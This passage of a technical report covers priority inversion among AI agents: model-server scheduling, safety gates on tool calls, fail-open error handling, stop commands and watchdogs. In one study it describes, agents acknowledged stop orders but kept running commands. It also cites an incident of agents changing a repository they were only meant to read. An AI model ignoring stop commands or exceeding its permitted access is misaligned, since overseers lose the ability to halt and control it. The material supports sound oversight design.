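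Sorting the queue by priority removes only part of the delay. Hua and colleagues point out that priority inversion can also occur inside the batch. When a batch contains both unread prompts and answers in progress, the server reads the prompts first, so a build agent's long prompt can delay the guard agent's answer even after the server has started generating it.

Running requests also hold memory. Yang and colleagues explain that in vLLM, a widely used server program, a waiting request can't displace a running one, whatever its priority. When memory runs out, vLLM moves some running requests to a separate queue, which it serves before any new request. An urgent call may therefore have to wait for background requests that aren't running either. In the example, this matters little if the 20 requests finish at different times, since a place becomes free every half second, but it matters much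 more if long answers have filled the memory and none will finish for several minutes.

An agent can also lose its place between steps, because when it returns from a tool call with a longer prompt, the server treats that prompt as a new request. If other requests have taken over the agent's memory in the meantime, the server has to process the old text again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MARS* and found that, under existing schedulers, reprocessed text made up 37 to 85 percent of all prompt tokens processed. Each scheduler had the same 8.2 million new tokens to process, but the totals ranged from 12.9 million to 56 million.

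MARS reduces this waste by admitting fewer agents at a time, depending on how much memory is free. An agent stays admitted until its whole task is finished. MARS also admits any helpers the agent starts, because otherwise the agent could be waiting for a helper that hasn't been admitted. In one test, 71 percent of tasks finished within three times the time they would have needed alone, compared with 7 percent under the best alternative. With complete coding tools, where running the tools takes much of the time, tasks finished 1.17 to 1.87 times as fast as under the fastest alternative.

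MARS keeps an agent admitted between steps but discards each call's priority when the call ends. It ranks the agent's next call by size and waiting time and has no measure of urgency. When memory is short, it admits agents with short prompts first, so a guard agent that starts with long logs could be left waiting for admission. A company using such a system would need to admit the guard agent immediately and maintain its priority throughout the rollback.

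### The cost of interrupting a request

A server can interrupt a request between two steps, but it must then do something with the request's memory. It can delete the cache and recompute it later, or copy it to the computer's main memory and load it back. Hua and colleagues estimate the time for a prompt of *n* tokens as:

```
load back:   β·n
recompute:   α₁·n² + α₂·n
```

The constants depend on the model and the hardware. Copying is better when *β* < *α₁n* + *α₂*, so it suits long prompts, while recomputing may be faster for short ones. The paper's text reverses this inequality, but its pseudocode correctly deletes the cache only when recomputing is faster.

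The urgent request can lose time too, because the memory is not free until the copy is complete. *ProServe* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by copying caches in the background before another request needs the space, so the server can release the memory immediately. It copies the caches of low-priority requests more often because those requests are the most likely to be interrupted. When an interrupted request resumes, the server loads the cache for each layer of the model while it computes the previous layer.

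Interrupting a request can block other agents as well as waste time. Hua et al. and Wang et al. both evict the lowest-priority requests first. If the documentation agent holds the deployment lock, its request may be evicted first, and the guard agent then waits for an agent that its own priority helped stop. Inherited priority therefore has to change the order of eviction as well as the order of the queue, and it has to apply to calls the server has already received.

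### Scheduling by content

Hua and colleagues designed their scheduler for emergency services, where the server must judge urgency from the request itself. It works as follows:

1. A small language model assigns each request one of five urgency levels, and another predictor estimates the length of the answer.
2. The server sorts requests by urgency, and equally urgent ones by the shortest remaining time.
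3. At every step, it selects the highest-ranked requests that fit in the batch. If the most urgent one is already generating its answer, newly selected prompts have to wait.
4. When memory runs short, it removes the least urgent request, choosing the one with the most work left if several are equally urgent.

In a simulation with bursts of up to 100 requests every tenth of a second, the most urgent requests took at most 0.08 seconds per generated token. That was 8.7 times as fast as under first come, first served and 1.7 times as fast as under an ordinary priority queue, so most of the improvement came from using priorities.

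The researchers also used about 1,000 real conversations with emergency hospital services. When requests arrived a second apart, in groups of up to five, the most urgent took 0.32 seconds per token, 167 times as fast as under first come, first served. When requests arrived a tenth of a second apart, the most urgent took 6.69 seconds per token even with the smallest groups. A 30-token answer would then take more than three minutes, too slow to help a caller with a life-threatening condition. Because a scheduler can be much faster than the alternative and still be too slow, a guard agent's designer should compare the waiting time with the deadline.

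When a classifier misjudges urgency, the most urgent requests wait longer. As the classifier's error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9, waiting time per token rose from 0.02 to 0.07 seconds at the highest urgency level and from 0.03 to 0.22 seconds at the next. The average over all levels fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12 seconds, because some less urgent requests went first by mistake, so an operator who watched only the average would have thought the system was improving.

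The classifier can also become a bottleneck, because every request must pass through it. When its running time increased from a millisecond to a second, the time per token for the most urgent requests rose from 0.01 to 0.37 seconds.

A company usually knows which of its agents is calling and which alert started the task. Its platform can therefore attach a priority without the delay of asking a model, whereas a hospital has to read the message to learn how urgent it is.

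The idea that a neural network may process things in the wrong order predates these schedulers. *Taming Algorithmic Priority Inversion in Mission-Critical Perception Pipelines*, an article in Communications of the ACM, applies the term "algorithmic priority inversion" to neural networks that interpret sensor data, and describes a way to reduce it. A driverless car could have this problem if it gave every part of a camera image the same priority, because the part showing a pedestrian would compete with the part showing the sky. This can happen without any task holding a lock. A model server has the same kind of problem if it processes an archive of old logs before a two-line alert.

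### Four tiers with headroom

Many services sort requests into a few priority tiers instead of judging each one individually. Llumnix, a scheduler that can move running requests between servers, has two priority levels, and Vestrum and colleagues extended it to handle up to ten. Requests in higher tiers go first, and each goes to the server with the most room.

To keep urgent requests from being crowded, the scheduler adds headroom to the memory that a server appears to be using. A server with an urgent request then looks fuller than it is, and new work tends to go elsewhere. For a server with memory *M*, the headroom for tier *p*, counting from zero, is:

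```
headroom = 0.20 · M · e^(−λp)
```

With four tiers and *λ* = 1, the headroom is 20, 7.4, 2.7 and 1 percent of memory, or 31 percent in total. But the scheduler adds a tier's headroom only while a request from that tier is present, so it protects a rollback already under way but keeps no memory free for a guard agent that has been idle for months. The company therefore still needs a reserve like the one described for rate limits.

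In simulations with three tiers, requests in the highest typically received their first token after 0.3 seconds, and those in the lowest after more than 3 seconds. Vestrum and colleagues then compared three, four and five tiers with a system that had no priorities and could not move requests. They concluded that four was consistently best. The figures below show how many times faster the slowest 1 percent of requests finished:

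| Workload | Requests | Three tiers | Four tiers | Five tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each tier | 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.13 | 3.04 |
| Equal numbers in each tier | 15,000 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.04 |
| Typical company, about 10% critical | 10,000 | 2.18 | 3.02 | 2.96 |
| Typical company, about 10% critical | 15,000 | 1.31 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The advantage of four tiers over five is small, and in the last row five did better. Average completion time improved more with five tiers in all four rows. These figures pool all the tiers, so they don't show how many tiers are best for urgent requests. Four is still a reasonable starting point for a company that wants to separate safety-critical, user-facing, ordinary and background work, but the study is weak evidence against a fifth tier.

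The gains shrank in the larger workload because every server was nearly full and moving a request no longer helped. A bad release may cause this kind of overload. Vestrum and colleagues recommend adding servers before the system reaches that point.

### How aging can undo a priority

Strict priorities can starve less urgent requests, and schedulers that favour short requests can starve long ones. *Chimera* (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) ranks requests by the total output the rest of an agent's task will need, shortest first. Ranking by the length of the current request cut waiting time by 26 to 48 percent compared with first come, first served, and ranking by the rest of the task cut it by a further 15 to 34 percent. But a long task may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving.

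Schedulers commonly prevent this with aging, which raises a request's priority as it waits. The details matter for a guard agent:

| System | When a request moves up | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | Every 30 seconds without service | Up one level, as far as the top |
| ProServe | After an adjustable waiting time | To the head of the queue |
| Chimera | After the scheduler has passed it over a set number of times | Ahead of all normal requests |

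Suppose a company applied MARS's rule to four urgency tiers. A background call would reach the top tier after 90 seconds. If user-facing traffic had kept 120 background calls waiting that long, they would all rank equal to the guard agent's next call and, having arrived earlier, would go first. Using the server with 20 places, the guard agent's waits would be:

| Rule at the server | Longest wait per call | Total for six calls |
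|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 60 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Priority, running calls not interrupted | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Priority, running calls interrupted | One step, plus the time to free memory | Usually seconds |
| Priority with unlimited aging, running calls not interrupted | 60 seconds | 6 minutes |

Aging therefore cancels the guard agent's entire priority advantage when the server is busiest. To prevent this, other requests should age only as far as the tier below the guard agent's. This delays them very little, because the rollback occupies one place in twenty for about a minute. Aging should protect background work from a constant stream of user requests, which can last all day. But an agent that inherits the guard agent's priority at a lock must be able to enter the top tier.

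The top tier needs its own limit, because a guard agent stuck in a loop could otherwise starve every other agent. Capping the number of calls it can have in progress would prevent that without affecting an ordinary rollback.

### Why a fair share is no guarantee

Fair sharing prevents starvation in a different way, by giving every agent an equal part of the server. Yang and colleagues found that dividing the server equally at every moment slows agents down. They instead work out the order in which agents would finish if they shared equally, and then give the agents as much capacity as they can use, in that order. To find it, they keep a counter *V* of the service each agent would have received so far:

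```
V rises at the rate M / N
F = V at arrival + C
```

*M* is the server's memory, *N* is the number of active agents, and *C* is the estimated cost of an agent's whole task. The agent with the lowest *F* goes first. A new agent slows the counter equally for everyone, so the scheduler never has to recalculate existing values of *F*.

In a test with 300 agents, this method reduced the average completion time by 57.5 percent compared with equal sharing at every moment. Ninety-two percent of the agents finished no later than they would have under equal sharing, and the worst delay was 26 percent. The method worked well even though its estimates were wrong by 53 percent on average. Yang and colleagues also proved that there is a fixed limit on how much later any agent can finish than it would with an ideal equal share.

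That guarantee is relative to a fair share, which may itself be too slow for a guard agent. Suppose an alert arrives when *V* is 100 million. Six small calls add about 14 million, so the guard agent's *F* is 114 million, and it goes ahead of most large coding tasks. If each call instead has to read 50,000 tokens of logs, the six calls add about 151 million, so *F* rises to 251 million and the guard agent falls behind many of those tasks.

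Weights can favour important requests without ranking them strictly. ProServe, which researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com helped develop, tries to maximise the total value of answers delivered on time. Under heavy load, it ranks requests at risk of missing their deadlines by:

```
weight / processing time
```

In most of the tests, high-priority requests had a weight of 2 and low-priority ones a weight of 1. A high-priority request that takes three times as long as a low-priority one scores 2/3, so it ranks below the low-priority request, which scores 1. For the guard agent's requests to always rank first, the ratio of its weight to any other agent's must exceed the largest possible ratio of their processing times. If its longest prompt takes 40 times as long as another agent's shortest, a weight of 40 against 1 only produces a tie.

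Huang and colleagues have a good reason for this design. In their tests, strict priority gave important customers fast answers but starved the rest, and total value fell. ProServe improved total value by up to 35 percent over other schedulers. That trade is sensible for ordinary customers but not for a rollback, because many prompt answers to routine questions do not make up for leaving a bad release in place. The company can use ProServe's rule for everyday traffic and put the guard agent above it.

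The same study tested separate servers for each priority class. Important requests did well, but the others did poorly because they could not use idle servers reserved for the important ones. ProServe wastes less capacity by sending a request to a moderately busy server if that server can still finish it on time, which leaves an emptier server free for a long or urgent request.

### Memory and processors on tool hosts

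A guard agent that gets quick answers from the model can still have to wait for the computer that runs its tools. Moving a file needs almost no memory, while compiling a program may need several gigabytes. If too many memory-intensive commands run at once, the computer runs out of memory and some of them fail.

*ToolSched*, from November 2026, delays commands to prevent this. An agent states how much memory, processor time and disk activity each command will need. The scheduler goes through its queue from front to back and starts the commands that fit. It treats memory as a hard limit but may overcommit the processor and disk slightly, because that only slows commands down. It also corrects the agents' estimates using the last 256 commands, which reduced the average error for memory from 420 to 43 megabytes.

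The researchers ran 75 programming and system tasks on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model had previously completed all of them within the time limit.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Total time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once, no scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Each task's peak demand set aside throughout | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

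ToolSched ran 29.4 percent more commands per second than the unscheduled system and avoided the 11 failures that occurred without scheduling. Staggering large commands clearly helps, but the exact percentage may change because the paper does not yet include repeated runs.

The scheduler has no field for urgency, and its handling of memory could starve a guard agent. Suppose eight build commands use half a gigabyte each and fill the computer's memory, and the guard agent's command needs 2 gigabytes. Whenever a build finishes, it frees only half a gigabyte, so the scheduler skips the guard agent's command and starts another build. This can continue as long as builds are queued. To prevent it, the scheduler would have to hold back lower-priority commands until four builds had finished and freed the 2 gigabytes.

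Recovery from memory shortages needs an exception too. ToolSched stops the command with the largest value of:

```
(memory used − memory requested) / running time
```

When ToolSched chooses which command to stop, it gives a high score to one that has just started and needs more resources than expected. The first command of a rollback could easily fit that description. After stopping a command, ToolSched restores the agent's files from a saved copy and tries again. Saving the copies took an average of 54 milliseconds per command, and the system had to restore one nine times in 1,946 commands. However, restoring local files does not reverse a change to a live service, so the scheduler should never stop a rollback command to make room for a build.

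An agent could also try to stagger its own commands. *PeakBench*, from August 2026, tested this with 300 tasks and eight models. It first had each model identify which tool calls depended on one another. It then gave the model the correct dependencies and had it choose when each call should start on computers with limited processor time and memory. Overload in the table combines how far demand exceeded the limits and for how long, so a value of 1 is equivalent to using twice the available memory for one second.

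| Method | Completion time | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Start every call as soon as possible | 8.62 s | 5.865 |
| One call at a time | 15.19 s | 2.925 |
| Best simple scheduling rule | 9.13 s | 2.925 |
| GPT-5, without resource measurements | 13.28 s | 3.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with resource measurements | 9.11 s | 2.938 |

Some overload remained even with one call at a time, presumably because some tools were too large for the smallest computer in the test. GPT-5 was best at identifying dependencies, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused the least overload when the models had no measurements, despite ranking sixth at identifying dependencies. How well a model understood a task therefore poorly predicted how safely it scheduled it. Measurements helped most models, and the best of them roughly matched a simple rule. Newer models may do better, but software can apply the rule without a model call.

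PeakBench covers only calls made by a single agent, which has a complete list of the calls it plans to make. When several agents compete, none has a complete list of all their planned calls, so the case for a shared scheduler is stronger.

### What to ask a provider for

A company that runs its own model server can change the software. One that rents a server for its exclusive use should ask the provider about the following settings:

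| Setting | What the guard agent needs |
|---|---|
| Priority | A label that the platform attaches to each call and can raise while the call is waiting |
| Interruption | Permission to displace running calls, with a stated limit on the wait |
| Memory | Eviction by priority, and a way to keep an agent's cache while it runs a tool |
| Long prompts | A limit on how much of a prompt the server reads in one step |
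| Aging | A ceiling one tier below the guard agent |
| Reporting | Separate waiting times for each tier, including the slowest 1 percent |

The last item makes it possible to check the others. Vestrum and colleagues warn that figures pooled across tiers can stay the same or get slightly worse even when priorities are working properly, because gains for the top tiers cause losses for the bottom ones.

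A customer of a hosted model that many companies share usually has much less control. It can order its own calls before sending them, but it can't choose which server receives them, which other requests are in the batch, or whose memory the server evicts. Buying a priority tier may help, but other customers can buy it too, and they may all need it during the same outage. A customer should therefore ask whether the tier comes with a maximum waiting time or only places its calls ahead of cheaper ones.

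Priority inheritance is especially difficult on a shared service. If the documentation agent's call is already queued when the guard agent needs the lock that the documentation agent holds, the company may have no way to raise that call's priority. It can cancel the call and resend it in a higher tier, but this saves time only if the new wait plus the repeated work is shorter than the time the old call still needs.

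The customer does control how much the guard agent uses the model. Short prompts and answers need less memory, so a busy server can fit them in sooner. Making fewer calls also reduces waiting. If engineers script the rollback in advance and the agent calls the model only once, to confirm which release to restore, a one-minute queue delays it by one minute instead of six.

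## Keeping safety checks and stop commands available under load

Even with its locks, its reserve and a fast model server, the guard agent can still have to wait for permission to act. A company may pass every tool call through a safety gate before the call takes effect. All the agents share that gate, as they would a lock, and it is busiest when many of them act at once.

### One queue for every tool call

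*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate that checks agents' tool calls in the kernel of an experimental operating system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gate first applies simple rules, which take 11.3 microseconds. A language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, which takes about 358 milliseconds. Because the model has a single lock, it handles calls one at a time, in order of arrival, and the gate can check about 2.8 calls a second.

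Son states that the gate has no priority inheritance, and that a low-trust agent making many calls can delay decisions about the most trusted agents. Suppose 50 routine calls are waiting when the guard agent makes an urgent one:

```
order of arrival:    50 × 0.358 s ≈ 18 s
order of priority:   at most 1 × 0.358 s ≈ 0.4 s
```

Ten agents that each send five calls at once are enough to create this queue. If a rollback takes ten tool calls and other agents keep refilling the queue, the guard agent waits 3 minutes when calls are handled in order of arrival, but less than 4 seconds when they are handled in order of priority. In the worst case, the guard agent already needs all of its 10 minutes, so waiting another 3 would make it miss its deadline.

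Son considers a priority queue straightforward to add but has not built one or measured the gate with many competing agents. Queue order matters more at the gate than priority inheritance, because inheritance could only speed up the check in progress. The gate, like the model server, should still honour priorities that agents inherit at other locks.

A priority queue cannot shorten a check already in progress. When Son ran the gate's model directly on the experimental system, which reads prompts one token at a time, the average check took 2.6 seconds. At that speed, ten urgent calls could wait up to 26 seconds if the gate handled calls by priority, and almost 22 minutes if it handled them in order of arrival.

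### Separate capacity for checks

Uber uses a language model to check messages to and from its customer-facing agents before passing them on. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains what makes these checks fast. About 93 percent of each prompt is the same every time, so the server can reuse earlier work, and the model answers with a single token.

In a test of one accelerator, the chip that runs the model, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds at every rate from 5 to 50 checks a second. The slowest 1 percent took at least 77 milliseconds at 5 checks a second, more than 100 at 30, and at least 104 at 50. The accelerator was less than 65 percent busy throughout, so an operator who watched only its utilisation would have had little warning of the slow checks. These times exclude network delays.

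Slow checks matter more when a task needs several. Suppose a gate for tool calls had the same response times and each check timed out after 100 milliseconds. At 30 calls a second, about 1 percent of checks would time out. If timeouts are independent, a rollback with ten tool calls would have at least one timeout about 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^10). Raising the limit to one second should avoid most of these timeouts and would add at most ten seconds to the rollback.

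Uber's gate also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up about 2.1 percent of its traffic, before they reach the accelerator. This protects the other checks, but the same rule would block a guard agent's call that included long logs, even when the queue was short.

In Son's system, the gate uses the same model that generates the agents' text. Uber's checks run on separate accelerators, and if one fails, the others continue. A company can estimate how many checkers it needs from:

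```
number of checkers > calls per second × seconds per check
```

If 40 agents each make a tool call every four seconds, they produce 10 calls a second. At 0.358 seconds per check, the company needs at least four checkers, and more to keep the queue short. Agents that monitor other agents need their own model capacity and rate-limit reserve for the same reason. This reserved hardware sits partly idle, and the company can't lend it out freely because a sudden burst of actions needs immediate checks.

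### Faster checks for urgent actions

Some actions are simple enough to check without a model. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that applies rules about an action's scope, content and origin before it consults a model. The rules alone gave the right result in 280 of 300 test cases, and the complete system in 282. Ninety-nine percent of the rule checks took less than half a millisecond. The system's policies covered the test cases well, so rules may handle fewer cases elsewhere. But a rollback is easy to describe in a rule that lets the guard agent restore the previous tested release while an alert about the current one is active. An urgent call that needs only this rule never joins the model's queue. Engineers do have to write the rule and update it whenever the deployment process changes.

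A company can also have an action checked before it is urgent. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tested signed passes that each approve one exact action, can be used once, and are valid only briefly. With 32 workers, 95 percent of actions got through the final check within 9.8 milliseconds if they already had a pass, compared with 334 milliseconds if they had to request one. But prepared actions took longer from start to finish, averaging 2.0 seconds instead of 0.5, because they waited in a batch.

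The company can prepare for a rollback early because, as soon as a new release goes out, it knows which release the guard agent would restore. If a pass lasted an hour, the company would issue 8,760 a year and might use two. At 358 milliseconds per check, the checking would take only 52 minutes a year. One of Wang's tests showed that a crash can use up a pass before the action happens, after which the gate blocks a second attempt. The guard agent should therefore have a spare pass if repeating the rollback is harmless.

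### When a check does not answer

A gate fails open if it allows an action when the check returns no result, and fails closed if it refuses the action. Son's gate fails closed. If its model is not loaded, has run out of memory or is deadlocked, the gate denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers. This can prevent repairs. For example, if a bad release broke the model, the rollback that would fix it can't run because it needs a check from that model.

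A single refusal can also make many later calls fail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. In tests with harmless medical tasks, its policy barred agents from registering patients, so most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. Across the harmless tasks, the gate stopped 15,291 calls, 61.7 percent of them for lack of authority or approval. This was expected because the agents had permission only to read data. The failures came from a strict policy rather than overload, but an overloaded gate could set off the same chain.

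Failing open is common, often because of how programmers handle errors. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 146 places, in 30 of the systems, where the program accepted an invalid reply or replaced it with a default. In one coding agent, an optional safety check treated an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request as permission. Two later safeguards would have refused the action after an error, but the first check had already turned the error into an ordinary approval. Overloading the model could therefore disable all three without anyone noticing. Most of the gaps were less serious. The researchers judged 23 exploitable, and in only one would the missing check have limited an attack.

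The better setting depends on the action. If *p* is the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *A* is the damage a harmful action does, and *D* is the damage from refusing a good one, failing open does less expected harm when:

```
p · A < (1 − p) · D
```

Suppose one in a thousand actions is harmful. If a wrong rollback would cost $100,000, each unchecked rollback has an expected cost of $100. If the bad release costs $500 a minute, delaying the rollback by ten minutes costs $5,000. Wrongly deleting old customer records might cost $1 million, so each unchecked deletion has an expected cost of $1,000, while storing the records for another day costs a few dollars.

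| Action | Possible harm from failing open | Possible harm from failing closed | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete customer records | Permanent loss of data | Higher storage costs | Closed |
| Publish a new release | Customers get a faulty version | The release is late | Closed |
| Restore the previous tested release | A working feature disappears for a while | The bad release keeps running | Separate approval in advance |
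| Show agents an advisory notice | An agent misses the notice | Nobody can change the system | Open |

The last row has a real counterpart in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), which introduces a tool that shows agents a notice asking them to withdraw from a group of servers. The tool fails open so that a fault in it can't block the servers.

The formula is reliable only if the estimate of *p* is accurate, and *p* may be much higher during an overload. For example, an agent stuck in a loop can overload the gate and send it unusually bad calls. A rollback should therefore go ahead without the model's answer only if the company has approved that exact action in advance, not because the check timed out.

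A limit on retries has to cover all layers of software together. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software around an agent, recommends that each failure have one stated limit on time and number of attempts, and that no layer retry what another has already retried. If three layers each make three attempts, one tool call can cause 27 checks, which at 358 milliseconds each would occupy Son's gate for almost 10 seconds.

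### A short list of emergency actions

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to fail closed without blocking emergency measures. The system controls robots that follow plans from a language model. A gate compares each action with a mission signed by an operator, and refuses the action if the signature is invalid, information is missing or the gate has an error. A separate policy allows a few emergency actions that the company has authorised in advance, each only under narrow conditions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. If the gate crashes, the robot must not fall back on the model's unchecked commands.

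The guard agent could have a similar list:

- pause all new releases;
- switch off the faulty feature;
- restore the previous tested release while an alert is active;
- call a human.

Ordinary software should check the conditions, using data that does not come from the guard agent's own reasoning. Wang adds that an emergency path needs its own authenticated authority, a defined scope and a record of each use. Otherwise, programmers may gradually come to use it as a general way to fail open.

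Even these actions can do harm. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that false warnings can keep a robot stopped indefinitely without making it unsafe. Similarly, a faulty alert could make the guard agent repeatedly roll back good releases. A limit of one automatic rollback per release would prevent that, but a human would have to step in if the first attempt failed. The robot study tested whether the gate blocked unauthorised actions but not how the emergency actions worked, and its proofs do not cover a gate flooded with requests.

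### Stop commands

A stop command must not need the lock, quota or queue of the agent it's meant to stop. Suppose a supervisor stops agents by sending them a message. If an agent's next model call is waiting in a one-minute queue, the agent can't respond to the message for at least a minute. If the agent has used up its quota, it may not respond until the quota refills. If the supervisor instead has to mark the agent as stopped in a shared file, the agent can't be stopped while it holds the lock on that file.

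An agent may also ignore a stop command. Munirathinam told agents to stop in the middle of a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 trials and ran about 2.5 further commands on average. They never mentioned the order when it was in a tool's output, and always acknowledged it but carried on when it was in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 percent of the time. These are old models, and newer ones may comply more often. But when the software around the agent ended the run, all 120 trials across six models stopped, compared with 23 percent when stopping depended on the agents' cooperation.

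Ending the run does not cancel commands the agent has already sent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, explains that an effective stop may require action in several places at once, each under the control of a different company. The study quotes the EU's AI Act, which describes a stop button that brings a system "to a halt in a safe state". For the guard agent's company, a complete stop would include:

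| Place | Action |
|---|---|
| Software around the agent | Start no new model or tool calls, and withdraw open requests for approval |
| Gateway | Refuse calls from the agent and any helpers it has started |
| Tool servers | Cancel running commands, or finish them if stopping halfway is more dangerous |
| Shared message boards and repositories | Block the agent's instructions to other agents |

Withdrawing the requests prevents a human from approving one an hour later and triggering the stopped agent's action. The last row reflects a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

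The stop command needs its own network connection, access key and small amount of computing capacity, all of which the company has to maintain and protect. Anyone who obtains the key could halt every agent, so the key should let its holder stop agents but not start them or change their instructions. A stop can also leave work half finished, which the lock manager then has to undo.

### Human approvals

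Human approvals are usually the slowest checks. If a reviewer takes 3 minutes per request and handles requests in order of arrival, an urgent request behind 12 routine ones waits 36 minutes. If the reviewer handles the most urgent request first, it waits at most 3 minutes for the current review to finish, and its own review takes another 3. Even 6 minutes is too long for the guard agent to wait, so a human should approve the rollback rule in advance.

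In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute a reviewer spends on one item delays all those behind it, so the best policy is to check an item only if it seems risky enough. As the queue grows, each minute of review delays more items, so the reviewer checks less. This is sensible for routine drafts, but for irreversible actions, the company should fix the standard in advance so that reviewers don't lower it when they are busy.

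Wang warns that always taking the request with the earliest deadline can starve those without urgent labels. Wang proposes aging, giving each customer a share of the reviewers' time, and reserving time for older, unclear cases, but has not tested these remedies. As on a model server, aging should not raise a request into the emergency tier.

Every request also needs a stated outcome if nobody answers. Wang's rule is that "expiration must never become automatic approval". For a new release, the default can be refusal. Refusing a rollback would leave the fault in place. A better default there is a smaller action that a human has already approved, such as switching off the faulty feature, while the system calls the next person on the list. This requires someone to be on call at night, and customers lose the feature until that person decides.

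### Watchdogs

A guard agent that crashes can't report its own failure, so a separate watchdog has to detect it. Restarting everything, as Pathfinder's watchdog did, would not undo changes the agents had already made. The watchdog should instead take limited actions, such as pausing new releases, starting a standby guard agent and calling a human.

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) shows what can happen without one. It describes an agent that helps researchers monitor fruit flies through a camera. During development, someone stopped a video service while working on something else, and nobody noticed for 51 hours that this had also stopped the recording. The researchers then moved the recording into a separately supervised program, added a check for stalled recording, and set the device to send regular messages to an outside service. A missing message serves as the alarm. In a later 26-day run,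 the recording continued while the agent was logged out for 11 days.

A longer time limit for silence tolerates more lost or late signals but delays the response to a crash. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has each agent send a signal, or heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and marks it as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. With an interval of 20 seconds, the watchdog reacts after 50 seconds. If the guard agent crashes just before an alert, the wait uses up 50 seconds of its 10 minutes, and the longest lease that fits falls from 5 minutes to 4 minutes 10 seconds. The documentation agent needs its lock for 4 minutes, so it has only 10 seconds to spare.

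With a shorter interval, the watchdog would detect failures sooner but raise more false alarms, since two lost heartbeats in a row are enough to trigger one. At 20-second intervals, an agent sends 4,320 heartbeats a day. If the network loses 1 percent of them at random, the watchdog raises a false alarm about every two days. At a loss rate of 0.1 percent, it raises one or two a year. Starting a standby guard agent by mistake does little harm, provided that the lock manager lets only one of the two agents carry out the rollback.

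Like lease renewals, heartbeats should come from the software around the agent. But that software may keep sending heartbeats while the agent is stuck, so the watchdog also needs evidence of progress, such as the time of the last completed step during a rollback. The watchdog should run on a different machine, with a different account and a separate way to reach a human, and without needing a language model. It can also message the person on call at the start of each shift, and that person has to check whether the watchdog has failed if the message does not arrive.

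## Testing for priority inversion

The guard agent now has a lock manager, a reserve and a place at the head of the queues. Together these should let it finish a rollback within 10 minutes of an alert. Everyday operation is poor evidence that they do, because the agent may act only twice a year and an inversion requires several things to happen at the same moment.

According to *Avoid priority inversion*, Android's guide for audio developers, there are no known automatic tools for finding priority inversions, especially before they happen. Tracing tools show them only afterwards, so the most important step is to read the code carefully and understand how its parts interact. Designers of agent systems can also check the protocol in a formal model, then measure the running system and deliberately overload it.

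### Checking the protocol in a formal model

A formal model describes a system so precisely that a program can work out everything the system might do. TLA+ is a language for writing such models, and TLC is a program that checks them. The designer lists the variables, such as who holds each lock, and the actions that change them, such as requesting a lock or crashing. Lamport (2005), in *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, describes how a checker like TLC explores the model:

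1. It begins with every permitted starting state.
2. For each state it has not yet examined, it works out every state that a single action could lead to.
3. It adds the new states to its list and checks the designer's rules in each one, for example that no two agents hold the same lock.
4. It continues until it finds a broken rule or has examined every state.

When a rule fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure. Yu, Manolios and Lamport reported in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* that engineers had used TLC to find errors in the design of a Compaq multiprocessor.

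Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, applied this method to agents that share data. In Khan's model, an agent reads some data, spends time generating an answer, and then writes the result. TLC found four ways for this to go wrong:

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes a result based on data that another agent changed in the meantime |
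| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that someone removed after the agent had chosen it |
| Causal cascade | An agent's result remains in place although the system has undone the work it relied on |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's tool calls take effect in a different order from the one it intended |

Two agents, two pieces of data and four operations were enough to produce all four. If TLC finds a fault in such a small model, larger systems have it too, because the extra agents can stay idle. Larger systems may also have faults that do not appear in the small model. One of Khan's models with two agents had 9.3 million states, which TLC examined in 38 seconds. With three agents and more operations, TLC had not finished after 10 minutes and 150 million states.

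Khan also ran GPT-4o agents on three small jobs and compared locking with validation at commit, a form of optimistic concurrency control. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation, out of 100 for each combination:

| Job | No control | Locking | Validation at commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner writes a plan and an executor follows it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
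| Three agents report, rank and resolve a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3 percent came from an agent that read an old version of the ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything, so there was no write to validate. A stricter form of validation also checks agents that only read.

On the ticket job, locking raised the cost by 62 percent with GPT-4o and by 124 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it added little on the other two jobs. Validation cost about the same as no control, although a closer comparison found that it used about 8 percent more tokens on the planning job. In a separate test with many conflicts, the extra token use was roughly proportional to the share of writes rejected. When half the writes were rejected, agents used about 54 percent more tokens.

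These figures do not include lost work. On the document job, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session, so the zeros in the table do not mean that both agents succeeded. Khan designed the jobs to produce different amounts of conflict, so they do not show how common the anomalies are. In 600 recorded runs of existing agent systems, Khan found no stale generation, mainly because few of those runs had agents changing data that others were reading.

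### Adding a limit on waiting

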